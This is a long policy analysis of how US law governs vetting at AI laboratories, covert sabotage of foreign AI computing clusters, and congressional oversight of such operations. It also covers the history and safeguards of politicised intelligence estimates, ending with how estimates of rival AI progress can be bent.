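Just Security reports that Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June 2026 executive order after companies objected. That month the government did briefly bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two Anthropic models. The presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) takes a softer approach. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies by early October 2026, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help officials might offer.

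Just Security proposes to match the checks to the harm an employee could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists.
- People who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would also answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts abroad.
- The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face checks similar to those for a security clearance.

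State law complicates vetting. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report, which could alert a spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. But then a researcher could lose a project or a job for reasons that neither the researcher nor the employer could see.

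The graded plan is still better than a nationality ban. It also lets a laboratory guard its weights by vetting the few people who handle them, without requiring a clearance from everyone who wants to discuss what the model can do. The risk of insider theft is a strong reason to control access to the weights, but a much weaker reason to hold policy debates in secret.

### Letting more people in

The June memorandum also ordered work to begin on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, who would "provide support to Federal efforts" when needed. This could improve the analysts' technical knowledge, but the memorandum does not give the experts any power to review an agency's conclusions or send a dissent to Congress. It also does not explain who would choose them or whether they would receive clearances.

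A cleared panel with the power to object would do more for accountability, but it would need protection. The General Advisory Committee gave the government independent advice on the hydrogen bomb, and its chairman later lost his clearance. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the government since 1960. The Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019, and it had to find another sponsor.

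Congress could give the members of an AI panel fixed terms and let them appeal to someone outside the agency if they lost their clearances. It could also require the panel to send dissents to the intelligence committees. *Lee* does not rule out such a law, because the court, in refusing to review clearance decisions, assumed that Congress had not acted. A president might argue that the law intruded on his constitutional control of secrets.

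Another remedy is to give every member of Congress one aide with the highest clearance. That would require about 535 people, fewer than one for every 5,000 who had access to classified information in 2019, so the added risk of leaks would be small. The benefit could also be small, because agencies would still decide who needed to know, and few congressional aides can judge a claim about training algorithms. The aides would be more useful if they could consult a technical panel.

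Foreign researchers and others without clearances can help too, if officials separate the technical question from the secret source. In the invented case of the manager at a rival laboratory, analysts could ask outside experts how much faster research would go if AI systems did most of the work with a given number of chips. The experts could answer without learning that the manager existed. They could judge whether the claim was plausible, though not whether the manager was telling the truth.

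## The rules for authorising covert sabotage, 1974 to 2026

A president who believes a rival is about to automate AI research can secretly order the CIA to sabotage the project. Until 1974 no statute required the president to approve such an operation personally or tell Congress about it. Congress now requires both. It has tightened the rules several times, usually after a scandal, but has never given itself the power to veto an operation in advance.

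### From scandal to statute

In the CIA's early decades, according to DeVine, officials briefed a few senior legislators on sensitive operations, usually orally and often in little detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2011) recounts that Congress learned in 1974 of covert military operations in Southeast Asia. Newspapers also reported that year that the CIA had worked to undermine Chile's elected government. That December Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to Congress. This made it harder for presidents to claim that the agency had acted without their knowledge.

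In 1975 a temporary Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, but could not establish whether any president had ordered the plots. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, reports of covert actions went to eight committees, according to the National Security Archive. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the list to the two intelligence committees.

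The 1980 act also let presidents limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, now known as the Gang of Eight. That April, President Jimmy Carter had sent soldiers on a failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without informing the committees, because he feared a leak. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress adopted his idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Senator Howard Baker secured a clause confirming that Congress had no power of approval.

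The new rules soon failed. In 1984, after the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours without properly informing the Senate committee, its director, William Casey, signed an agreement on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 he signed an addendum promising advance notice when the CIA first supplied significant military equipment in a continuing operation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that several months earlier President Ronald Reagan had signed a secret finding authorising missile transfers to Iran. Congress learned of the sales only that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Officials had used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although Congress had cut off funding for the rebels.

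The committees that investigated the Iran-Contra affair blamed individuals for breaking the law and found no fault in the law itself. Conner argues in *Intelligence Oversight* that the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1991 therefore only put existing reporting rules into statute. But a president could have withdrawn those internal rules without asking Congress. The act required presidential findings authorising covert action to be in writing, and it banned retroactive findings like the one Reagan had signed for an earlier arms shipment. It also required a finding for covert action by any government agency, not just the CIA. The House passed the final text by 419 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228*.

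### What a president must sign and report

Two sections of federal law contain the main rules. Section 3091, the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity. Section 3093, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets stricter rules for operations that meet the definition of covert action. A finding under this section must:

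- conclude that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security;
- be in writing, although in an emergency the president can decide first and complete the document within 48 hours;
- name each agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it;
- specify whether the government expects to use an outside party, such as a foreign government.

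A finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute. Sabotaging a foreign data centre would almost certainly break the host country's law and might break international law, but section 3093 mentions neither. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity.

Covert actions also must not be intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. The CIA could not, for example, plant false stories about a rival's AI progress in foreign newspapers to sway a vote in Congress.

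Normally the president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can restrict the report to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and send the remaining committee members a general description. After 180 days the president must either show them the finding or submit new reasons for withholding it. The law sets no limit on how many times the president can renew the restriction.

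A president who gives no advance notice must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In December 1986, as the Iran-Contra affair unfolded, the Justice Department concluded in a memorandum that this phrase gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. Both committees rejected that reading. President George H. W. Bush later promised to notify them "within a few days" in the rare cases where he gave no prior notice, but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. In the report that accompanied the 1991 act, congressional negotiators agreed that the phrase meant "a few days". They also admitted that Congress could not settle the constitutional question, and no court has settled it since.

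The law is also unclear about how much detail the committees can demand. Under section 3091, nothing in the intelligence statutes permits an agency to withhold information from them merely because it is classified. But section 3093 requires reports on covert action only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. If a committee asks for an informant's identity so that it can assess the informant, it can cite section 3091, and the agency can cite section 3093 to refuse.

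### What Congress can do without a veto

The U.S. Code explicitly does not require the committees' approval before an operation starts. Congress can block an operation only by passing a law or cutting off funds, according to the BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action*. The president can veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

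Congress has changed covert actions that lasted for years. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, by a former House subcommittee staff director, gives two examples. In the early 1980s Edward Boland, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, backed limits on aid to the Contras. He and the foreign affairs chairman arranged a secret session of the House so that every member could hear the facts before debating a ban, and Congress cut off the money in 1984. Under President George H. W. Bush, Congress attached conditions to the CIA's military aid to rebels in Angola, and a senior official later said the conditions had helped negotiations.

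Both programmes needed new money every year, and newspapers had already exposed the Contra operation, but sabotage of a single AI training run might be over in a day. The CIA can start an operation with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already funded, and legislators get their chance to object when the agency asks them to refill it. An agency may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has specifically denied funds, but Congress would have to know about the activity in time to deny them.

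Before a quick operation, a legislator's most useful option is to object privately. A president may hesitate if senior members of both parties warn that the plan is reckless, because those members could cause political trouble if it failed. The Senate committee can also use its influence over nominations to senior CIA posts. But the president can still go ahead.

### How the military avoids a finding

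The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", which Congress has never defined in statute. The negotiators of the 1991 act explained that they meant operations under a US military commander, connected with current or expected fighting, in which the overall American role would be apparent or publicly acknowledged. An unannounced raid before a declared war could qualify, but a secret peacetime attack that the government never planned to acknowledge would fit the description poorly.

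Computer attacks are most useful when the target cannot tell who carried them out, but defence officials were unsure whether a hidden military cyber operation counted as covert action. They therefore largely confined themselves to operations they could conduct openly. In 2018 congressional negotiators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the matter. The negotiators saw no reason to allow secret military operations on land and at sea but not in computer networks.

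Congress therefore declared that a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the president or the secretary of defence can authorise one, even where there is no fighting. The operation must be part of a suitable military plan, help deter or defend against attacks on the United States, or support military information operations. It needs no finding, and the Pentagon does not have to tell the intelligence committees beforehand.

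Instead, the secretary of defence must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. Under the U.S. Code, an operation is sensitive if the target is a country that the United States is not openly fighting and risks such as collateral damage, political retaliation and unwanted detection are at least medium. The Pentagon assesses these risks itself. If it rates them all as low, the committees may not hear about the operation until their next quarterly briefing.

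Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that the 48-hour rule does not change the oversight of some preparatory operations, in which military hackers get into a network before a conventional attack. This matters because gaining access can be riskier than using it, since a target that finds the intruder may expect an attack and respond as though one had begun. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no change to these rules in the latest defence law, although it requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage.

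### Disabling a foreign AI cluster

Suppose the US president wants to disable a cluster of computers that a rival country is using to train an AI model. The two countries are at peace. The plan is to damage the cluster through its cooling controls and hide the American role.

If the CIA carries out the sabotage, the operation is covert action and needs a presidential finding, even if the agency's hackers use access they originally gained for spying. The president would normally notify the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight beforehand, but might notify them late for fear of a leak.

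Cyber Command, the military's force for computer operations, could run the same attack without a finding. Since the command's creation in 2010, one officer has normally led both it and the NSA, so the attack might use almost the same technical staff and access. The president's lawyers would have to argue that the 2018 law covers the attack. That would be fairly easy if the laboratory's models were helping to hack American networks, because the attack could count as defence, but harder if the president only wanted to stop the rival from pulling ahead. The law also covers operations in a military plan "as directed by the President or the Secretary", a phrase a lawyer could read broadly enough to include almost anything the president orders.

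The cyber exception would not cover explosives planted by special forces. A secret bombing in peacetime would require a presidential finding unless it met the older test for traditional military activities. The exception also would not automatically cover CIA officers who helped Cyber Command. In 1991 the negotiators warned that unattributable CIA support for a military operation might itself be covert action.

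An ally might also carry out the sabotage or share in it, as Israel reportedly did in Olympic Games, a joint operation with the United States against Iran's centrifuges. If the ally acts on behalf of the United States, the president needs a finding that discloses the use of an outside party. Secretly supplying the malicious software would probably require a finding too, because that would itself be a hidden American effort to change conditions abroad. If the ally acts for its own reasons and receives only intelligence about the cluster, the American part may not be covert action, but the committees would still have a right to hear about it if it was significant.

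The rules are less clear when the president merely asks an ally to act. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that treated any request to a foreign government to conduct a covert action for the United States as a covert action itself. President Bush refused to sign it, arguing that the vague word "request" could inhibit diplomats and deter other governments from discussing sensitive subjects, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991). The chairmen of both intelligence committees had written to him the day before that they did not mean to cover preliminary contacts, but after his refusal Congress dropped the provision on requests. A president could now hint that an attack would be welcome and argue that the ally chose to act alone.

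| Route | Who signs | Who learns of it | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, normal notice | President | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | President; Congress only by law or by denying money |
| CIA, restricted notice | President | Gang of Eight; other committee members get a general description | Before it starts, for the Gang of Eight | President; Congress only by law or by denying money |
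| CIA, late notice | President | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" after it starts | President; Congress may learn too late |
| Cyber Command | President or secretary of defence | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards if sensitive; otherwise quarterly | President or secretary of defence; Congress only by law or by denying money |
| Ally acting for the United States | President, for the American part | Same as for the CIA | Same as for the CIA | Ally or president; Congress can cut off American help |
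| Ally acting for itself, using US intelligence | Probably no finding | Intelligence committees, if the help is significant | Beforehand, if officials anticipate a significant activity | Ally; president can withhold help |

The Cyber Command route gives Congress the least warning. It also sends notice to committees that specialise in military budgets and operations, rather than to the intelligence committees, which regularly examine estimates of foreign AI progress. A few legislators sit on both kinds of committee, but DeVine asks whether this is enough to keep the intelligence committees informed.

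### Threatening sabotage

An open threat does not require a finding, because an activity is covert action only if the government means to hide its role. A president could announce that the United States will disable any foreign cluster that exceeds a certain limit, even if the threat were a bluff. The 1991 negotiators wrote that acknowledged activities are not covert action even when they mislead an adversary about American military capabilities. The ban on influencing American opinion applies only to covert action, so it would not stop a public bluff that also misled voters.

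A private warning from an ambassador would probably count as traditional diplomacy and so need no finding either. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, could therefore become American policy without a finding. An anonymous threat passed through a CIA front would probably need one.

If the CIA tried to make the threat credible by planting destructive software in a rival's data centre for later use, it would struggle to argue that it was only gathering intelligence. The 2018 law, however, explicitly includes "associated preparatory actions" in the military exception, so Cyber Command could plant the same software without the president having to sign anything under the covert-action law.

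### How well the committees work

The committees have strong formal powers, but their members have little reason to use them. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress is partly to blame for its own weak oversight. Intelligence work wins few votes, and few outside groups reward a legislator who masters it. Term limits on the House committee forced members off as they gained experience, and separate appropriations committees controlled much of the spending.

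Loch Johnson, another scholar of intelligence, has found more "cheerleaders" for the agencies in Congress than champions of accountability. The Just Security article describes members who work in isolation from their colleagues, hesitate to seek outside views and give up when an administration resists. Its examples include the failure to investigate Iran-Contra adequately and to question the Obama administration's assumptions about the Syrian rebels it was arming. The Contra and Angola cases show that the intelligence committees can do better, but in those cases their members worked with colleagues outside the committees, and Congress debated the policy openly. Members could not easily do either over a secret attack on an AI laboratory.

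The Gang of Eight is in a still weaker position. Critics complain that its members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss a briefing with other committee members. Supporters say the arrangement protects dangerous operations and still lets eight powerful people object. Experienced politicians can judge whether a raid is worth the risk to soldiers, so the arrangement may be adequate for such decisions. It is much less adequate when the case for sabotage rests on a technical estimate of a rival's AI research.

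Recent disputes have mostly involved open military attacks, to which the covert-action rules do not apply. Before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House told leading Republicans in Congress but not Democrats, according to a CNN report cited by PolitiFact. According to NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike*, the administration said it had tried to reach the Democratic leaders, but Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, reportedly received no notice. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Trump's Decision to Launch Direct Strikes*, Warner (2025) complained that the president had also disregarded "the consistent conclusions of the intelligence community".

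In October 2025 President Donald Trump confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). The administration did not notify Congress before US forces captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said notice could have endangered the mission and American troops. This argument would be weaker for a cyberattack with no Americans on the ground, although a leak could still let the target disconnect its machines.

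Before the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on the Tuesday and reached seven of the eight by telephone on the Friday night, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). Congress had not authorised the attack, as OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports. Warner and Himes objected publicly once it had begun, according to Axios' *Democrats demand war powers vote after U.S. strikes Iran* (2026). They had received better notice than in 2025 but had no more power to prevent the attack.

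Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. From January 2027 the party can choose what the intelligence committees investigate, but it will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to change the law on covert action.

### The British alternative

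Britain's Parliament has even less say before an operation. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a senior minister, normally the foreign secretary, can authorise the foreign intelligence service MI6 or the electronic spying agency GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise break British law. The minister need not tell any parliamentary committee in advance. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members the prime minister nominates, can generally examine an operation only once it is over, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports.

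Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, reviews these authorisations afterwards, with a specialist staff and full access to the agencies' records. American law gives judges no comparable role in reviewing findings.

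## Political pressure on intelligence estimates and the safeguards against it, 1976 to 2026

Legislators who are told of a plan to sabotage a foreign AI laboratory are unlikely to notice if someone has distorted the intelligence estimate behind it to suit a policy.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. Ordinary contact between analysts and policymakers does not count, because analysts have to know what a president needs to decide. Rovner thinks the danger is greatest when the evidence is incomplete and supports several interpretations. Hedged estimates don't help people who want to win an argument, so they push for more certainty than the evidence allows.

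### Who bends an estimate, and how

Sometimes a senior official asks for different wording. In June 1969 the CIA was drafting an estimate that a new version of the Soviet SS-9 missile did not carry several warheads that could each hit a separate target, which contradicted a recent public statement by the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to "clarify" the passage, according to the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff in *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays. The drafters changed the wording but kept the conclusion. A few months later Laird objected through an aide to a paragraph in the next estimate. The paragraph said the Soviet Union could not find a way to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted it, but the State Department's intelligence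 bureau put it back as a dissent.

Managers inside an agency can apply similar pressure. According to War on the Rocks, some 50 analysts at Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, complained in 2015 that senior officers had changed their assessments of the Islamic State. The Pentagon's inspector general later rejected the charge that the officers had falsified intelligence.

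Analysts can also slant their own work. In the late 1960s CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not moving weapons through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, even as evidence mounted that it was. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Michael Warner, 2019) cites a CIA history whose author interviewed people involved. As Nixon had suspected, some of them had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia.

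Politicians, including opponents of a policy, may leave an estimate unchanged and quote only the parts that help them. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright complained in a hearing that CIA Director Richard Helms's secret testimony about Soviet missiles did not match what Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was saying in public. Laird could not answer him fully without declassifying the estimate and exposing sources.

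An official who chooses the analysts may not need to interfere with their work at all.

### Team B

In 1964 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 land-based intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. It had 1,371. By the mid-1970s several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the annual estimates were still too complacent. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Gerald Ford to commission a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. It was an election year, and a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1993) described the exercise as a sop to the right wing of Ford's party.

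Team B, the outside group, had three panels and received the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became Team A. The panels on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy had a useful exchange with Team A. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives, whose members all took a dark view of Soviet intentions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies weakened their own side by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous scholars and officials. Someone then leaked the panel's conclusions to the press.

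Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a group set up to find out why past estimates had been wrong should naturally consist of people who disagreed with those estimates. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had examined only procedure and refused to say which team was right, although an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

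Moynihan proposed judging the two sides by how well they predicted events. The official estimates of the 1960s had failed this test, but Pipes's panel did no better. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It treated the absence of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous. It also saw a relentless military build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut back the rate of spending. Garthoff writes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. He had worked on earlier estimates, so he was not neutral, but the later counts support him. The CIA's response was less dismissive. A comment in the agency's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepted that analysts had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking.

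The exercise had little direct effect on the official estimate. The Senate committee still wanted outsiders to challenge estimates, but recommended panels with a broad range of views. A panel on Chinese AI would have the same flaw as Pipes's if its members all expected China to win, or all thought Chinese laboratories could only copy.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, the agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, American inspectors found that none of this was true.

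Patricia Wald, a former federal judge, served on the presidential commission that investigated the failure. Her *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006) describes how the agencies went wrong. Their judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary rockets. But it accepted the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Its officials told the commission that the department did so because it did not want to contradict this conclusion before a war. Only the State Department dissented from it.

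The biological judgment depended heavily on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who supplied more than 100 reports about mobile weapons laboratories. A foreign intelligence service held him and would not let American officers interview him. Some CIA officials doubted his account, which he had made up, but their doubts did not reach everyone who relied on it.

Analysts also required proof that Saddam Hussein had disarmed, rather than proof that he still had weapons, because he had used chemical weapons before and had lied to inspectors. Nobody seriously considered that he might have destroyed his weapons but wanted his neighbours to think he still had them.

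The public version was worse than the secret one because officials dropped 15 of the original's 40 caveats. The phrase "most agencies believe" also hid that the dissenters were sometimes the government's best experts on the disputed point.

### Error without pressure?

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in 2004 and the presidential commission in 2005. Neither found that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. Media Matters (2006), a liberal watchdog, quotes the commission's finding that the agencies "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure", but notes that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers, including the president, had used the intelligence.

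Critics disputed the finding. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, asked why the estimates had become so much more alarming during 2002 if nobody had pressed for it, and noted that senior officials had demanded raw intelligence and set up their own intelligence unit in the Pentagon. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) later said the commission had ignored claims that an intelligence officer had lost his job after refusing to falsify his reporting, though it acknowledged that the claims might be untrue.

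The commission came close to the critics' view. According to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, analysts all denied that pressure had changed their judgments, but the commissioners thought the analysts had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". Analysts might not notice such an influence, and few would want to admit it. The strongest evidence for the critics is that Energy Department officials held back a doubt because a war was coming, though they gave no sign that anyone had ordered them to agree.

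Within a month of the report, the White House agreed to adopt 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations. It rejected a recommendation for sanctions against the two intelligence units whose mistakes seemed least excusable.

### The safeguards

Congress had required intelligence to be objective and "independent of political considerations" since 1992, but this did not prevent the intelligence failure over Iraq. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for alternative analysis and for standards of good analytical work. It also required the director to appoint an official, now called the analytic ombudsman, to whom analysts could complain about politicisation.

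The director's office (ODNI) put the standards into Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and replaced by *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of tradecraft, including describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions, considering other explanations, and saying how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Significant disagreements between agencies must reach the reader.

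When analysts express a probability in words, they must use one of two sets of terms with fixed meanings:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
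| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or have little confidence in a source whose story makes an attack seem very likely. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The estimate in the invented case of the laboratory manager, "likely, with moderate confidence", would break this rule.

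A critic in The Cipher Brief considers the scale cumbersome and thinks analysts rarely consult it. He argues that much of their most useful work is done in a quick email or telephone call. But informal advice is harder to check later.

The ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate and open inquiries. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) describes a case from 2020, when Barry Zulauf held the post. Analysts told him that officials were distorting assessments of Russian and Chinese interference in American elections. Almost all had already asked their managers for help and got none. They were taking a risk, because managers control assignments, travel and performance reviews. Zulauf traced the problem to the top of ODNI, where he worked. He told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law and the directive, and he carried a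 signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead sent the report to the Senate unchanged.

Zulauf's letter to the Senate is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election. The next director accepted his findings and introduced more training, but the letter came too late to inform voters. The process also depended on Ratcliffe's willingness to let an official he could remove criticise him.

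### Rewriting a loose claim

An official might tell a newspaper that "China is about to overtake us in AI". The claim has no date, and it doesn't specify whose models would overtake whose, or at what. An estimate that followed Directive 203 might read like this, with invented evidence and figures:

> A Chinese company is unlikely (20–45%) to release, by the end of 2027, a general-purpose AI model that outscores every American model then on public sale in an agreed set of unpublished tests of coding, science and computer security. Last year's estimate was "very unlikely", but recent Chinese models have had better results. Confidence in this judgment is moderate. Tests of released Chinese models are reliable, but reporting on unreleased ones comes from two informants, one of whom works for a competitor. The judgment assumes that American limits on chip exports stay roughly the same and that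 no Chinese company steals an American model. If either assumption is wrong, the probability is higher. Evidence of a much larger Chinese training run would also raise it. Chinese developers may have trained their models on questions that resemble the tests. If so, the scores understate the real gap. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissents. It sees a roughly even chance, because it expects new training methods to reduce the need for chips.

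In January 2028, anyone with the test results could see whether the event had happened. One result would not show whether the probability was right, but an auditor with a hundred such judgments could check whether events that analysts called unlikely happened 20–45% of the time.

The new term still covers both 20% and 45%, and a president might reasonably act at 45% but not at 20%. An official could also truthfully tell reporters that the agencies see up to a 45% chance of China overtaking. Directive 203 would not prevent this, because it doesn't apply to politicians who quote the analysts.

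### The dismissals of 2025

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Weeks earlier the council, which writes the joint estimates of all the agencies, had rejected President Donald Trump's claim that Venezuela's leader was directing an "invasion" by the gang Tren de Aragua, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). The administration had used the claim to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law.

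Gabbard's office said that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence and that the two officials had opposed Trump. The office gave no examples, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC, which reported that each official had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's offices to her own, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. The council belongs to ODNI, which is an ordinary reason for the move, but the move also put the analysts closer to a political appointee. Critics cited in Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* feared that Gabbard's wider campaign was depriving the agencies of expertise they needed.

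In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with military intelligence, judged that American bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Its assessment, which leaked, was preliminary and made with low confidence. Trump said the bombs had "obliterated" the sites, and the CIA's director soon said that newer intelligence showed severe damage. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the DIA's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a "loss of confidence" and did not publicly identify an error.

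The Sihanoukville analysts had done what Gabbard accused Collins and Langan-Riekhof of doing, so her accusation could have been true. But Michael Warner warns that politicians also use charges of politicisation to gain an advantage in policy debates. To tell a valid charge from a tactical one, an outsider would need to see which judgment the analysts had allegedly slanted and what evidence they had ignored, and Gabbard's office offered neither.

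Directive 203 did not protect any of these officials, because it sets standards for analysis and does not give anyone job security. The greater damage may be to later estimates, because analysts could soften their judgments to avoid the same fate. An ombudsman would have difficulty detecting this, since there would be no order or deleted paragraph to find.

### Why rival AI is easy to politicise

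American officials could count Soviet missile silos from satellite photographs and still disagree about who was ahead. The Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missile launchers in 1969. But in 1980 the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. People could argue for more weapons by citing launchers, or for arms control by citing warheads.

AI offers many more measures to choose from. A country can lead in AI test scores but trail in chips, cost, number of users or military applications. Developers can also train models for the tests, and a laboratory's best model may be unreleased.

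The people who understand these measures best often work for companies with an interest in the answer. An American laboratory that wants government contracts or lighter regulation gains if officials think China is close behind, but it may tell investors that its lead is safe. A Chinese laboratory has reason to boast when it raises money and to be modest if it fears new export controls. Analysts should treat the laboratories as interested sources, though they may be right. The Air Force had a similar interest in estimates of Soviet strength because it would operate many of the new weapons. For decades, it argued in dissents to the estimates that the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority. Its forecasts were usually higher than the CIA's, but in 1964 even the Air Force predicted far too few Soviet missiles.

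Politicians can use an estimate of China's progress in AI whether it shows China catching up or far behind. If China is catching up, Congress may spend more on AI or loosen safety rules, and if it is far behind, officials can claim that export controls are working. Analysts also tend to correct for their last mistake. After underestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s, they overestimated it later in the decade. President George W. Bush wondered whether analysts had played down the threat in a 2007 estimate on Iran because they feared repeating their mistake over Iraq.

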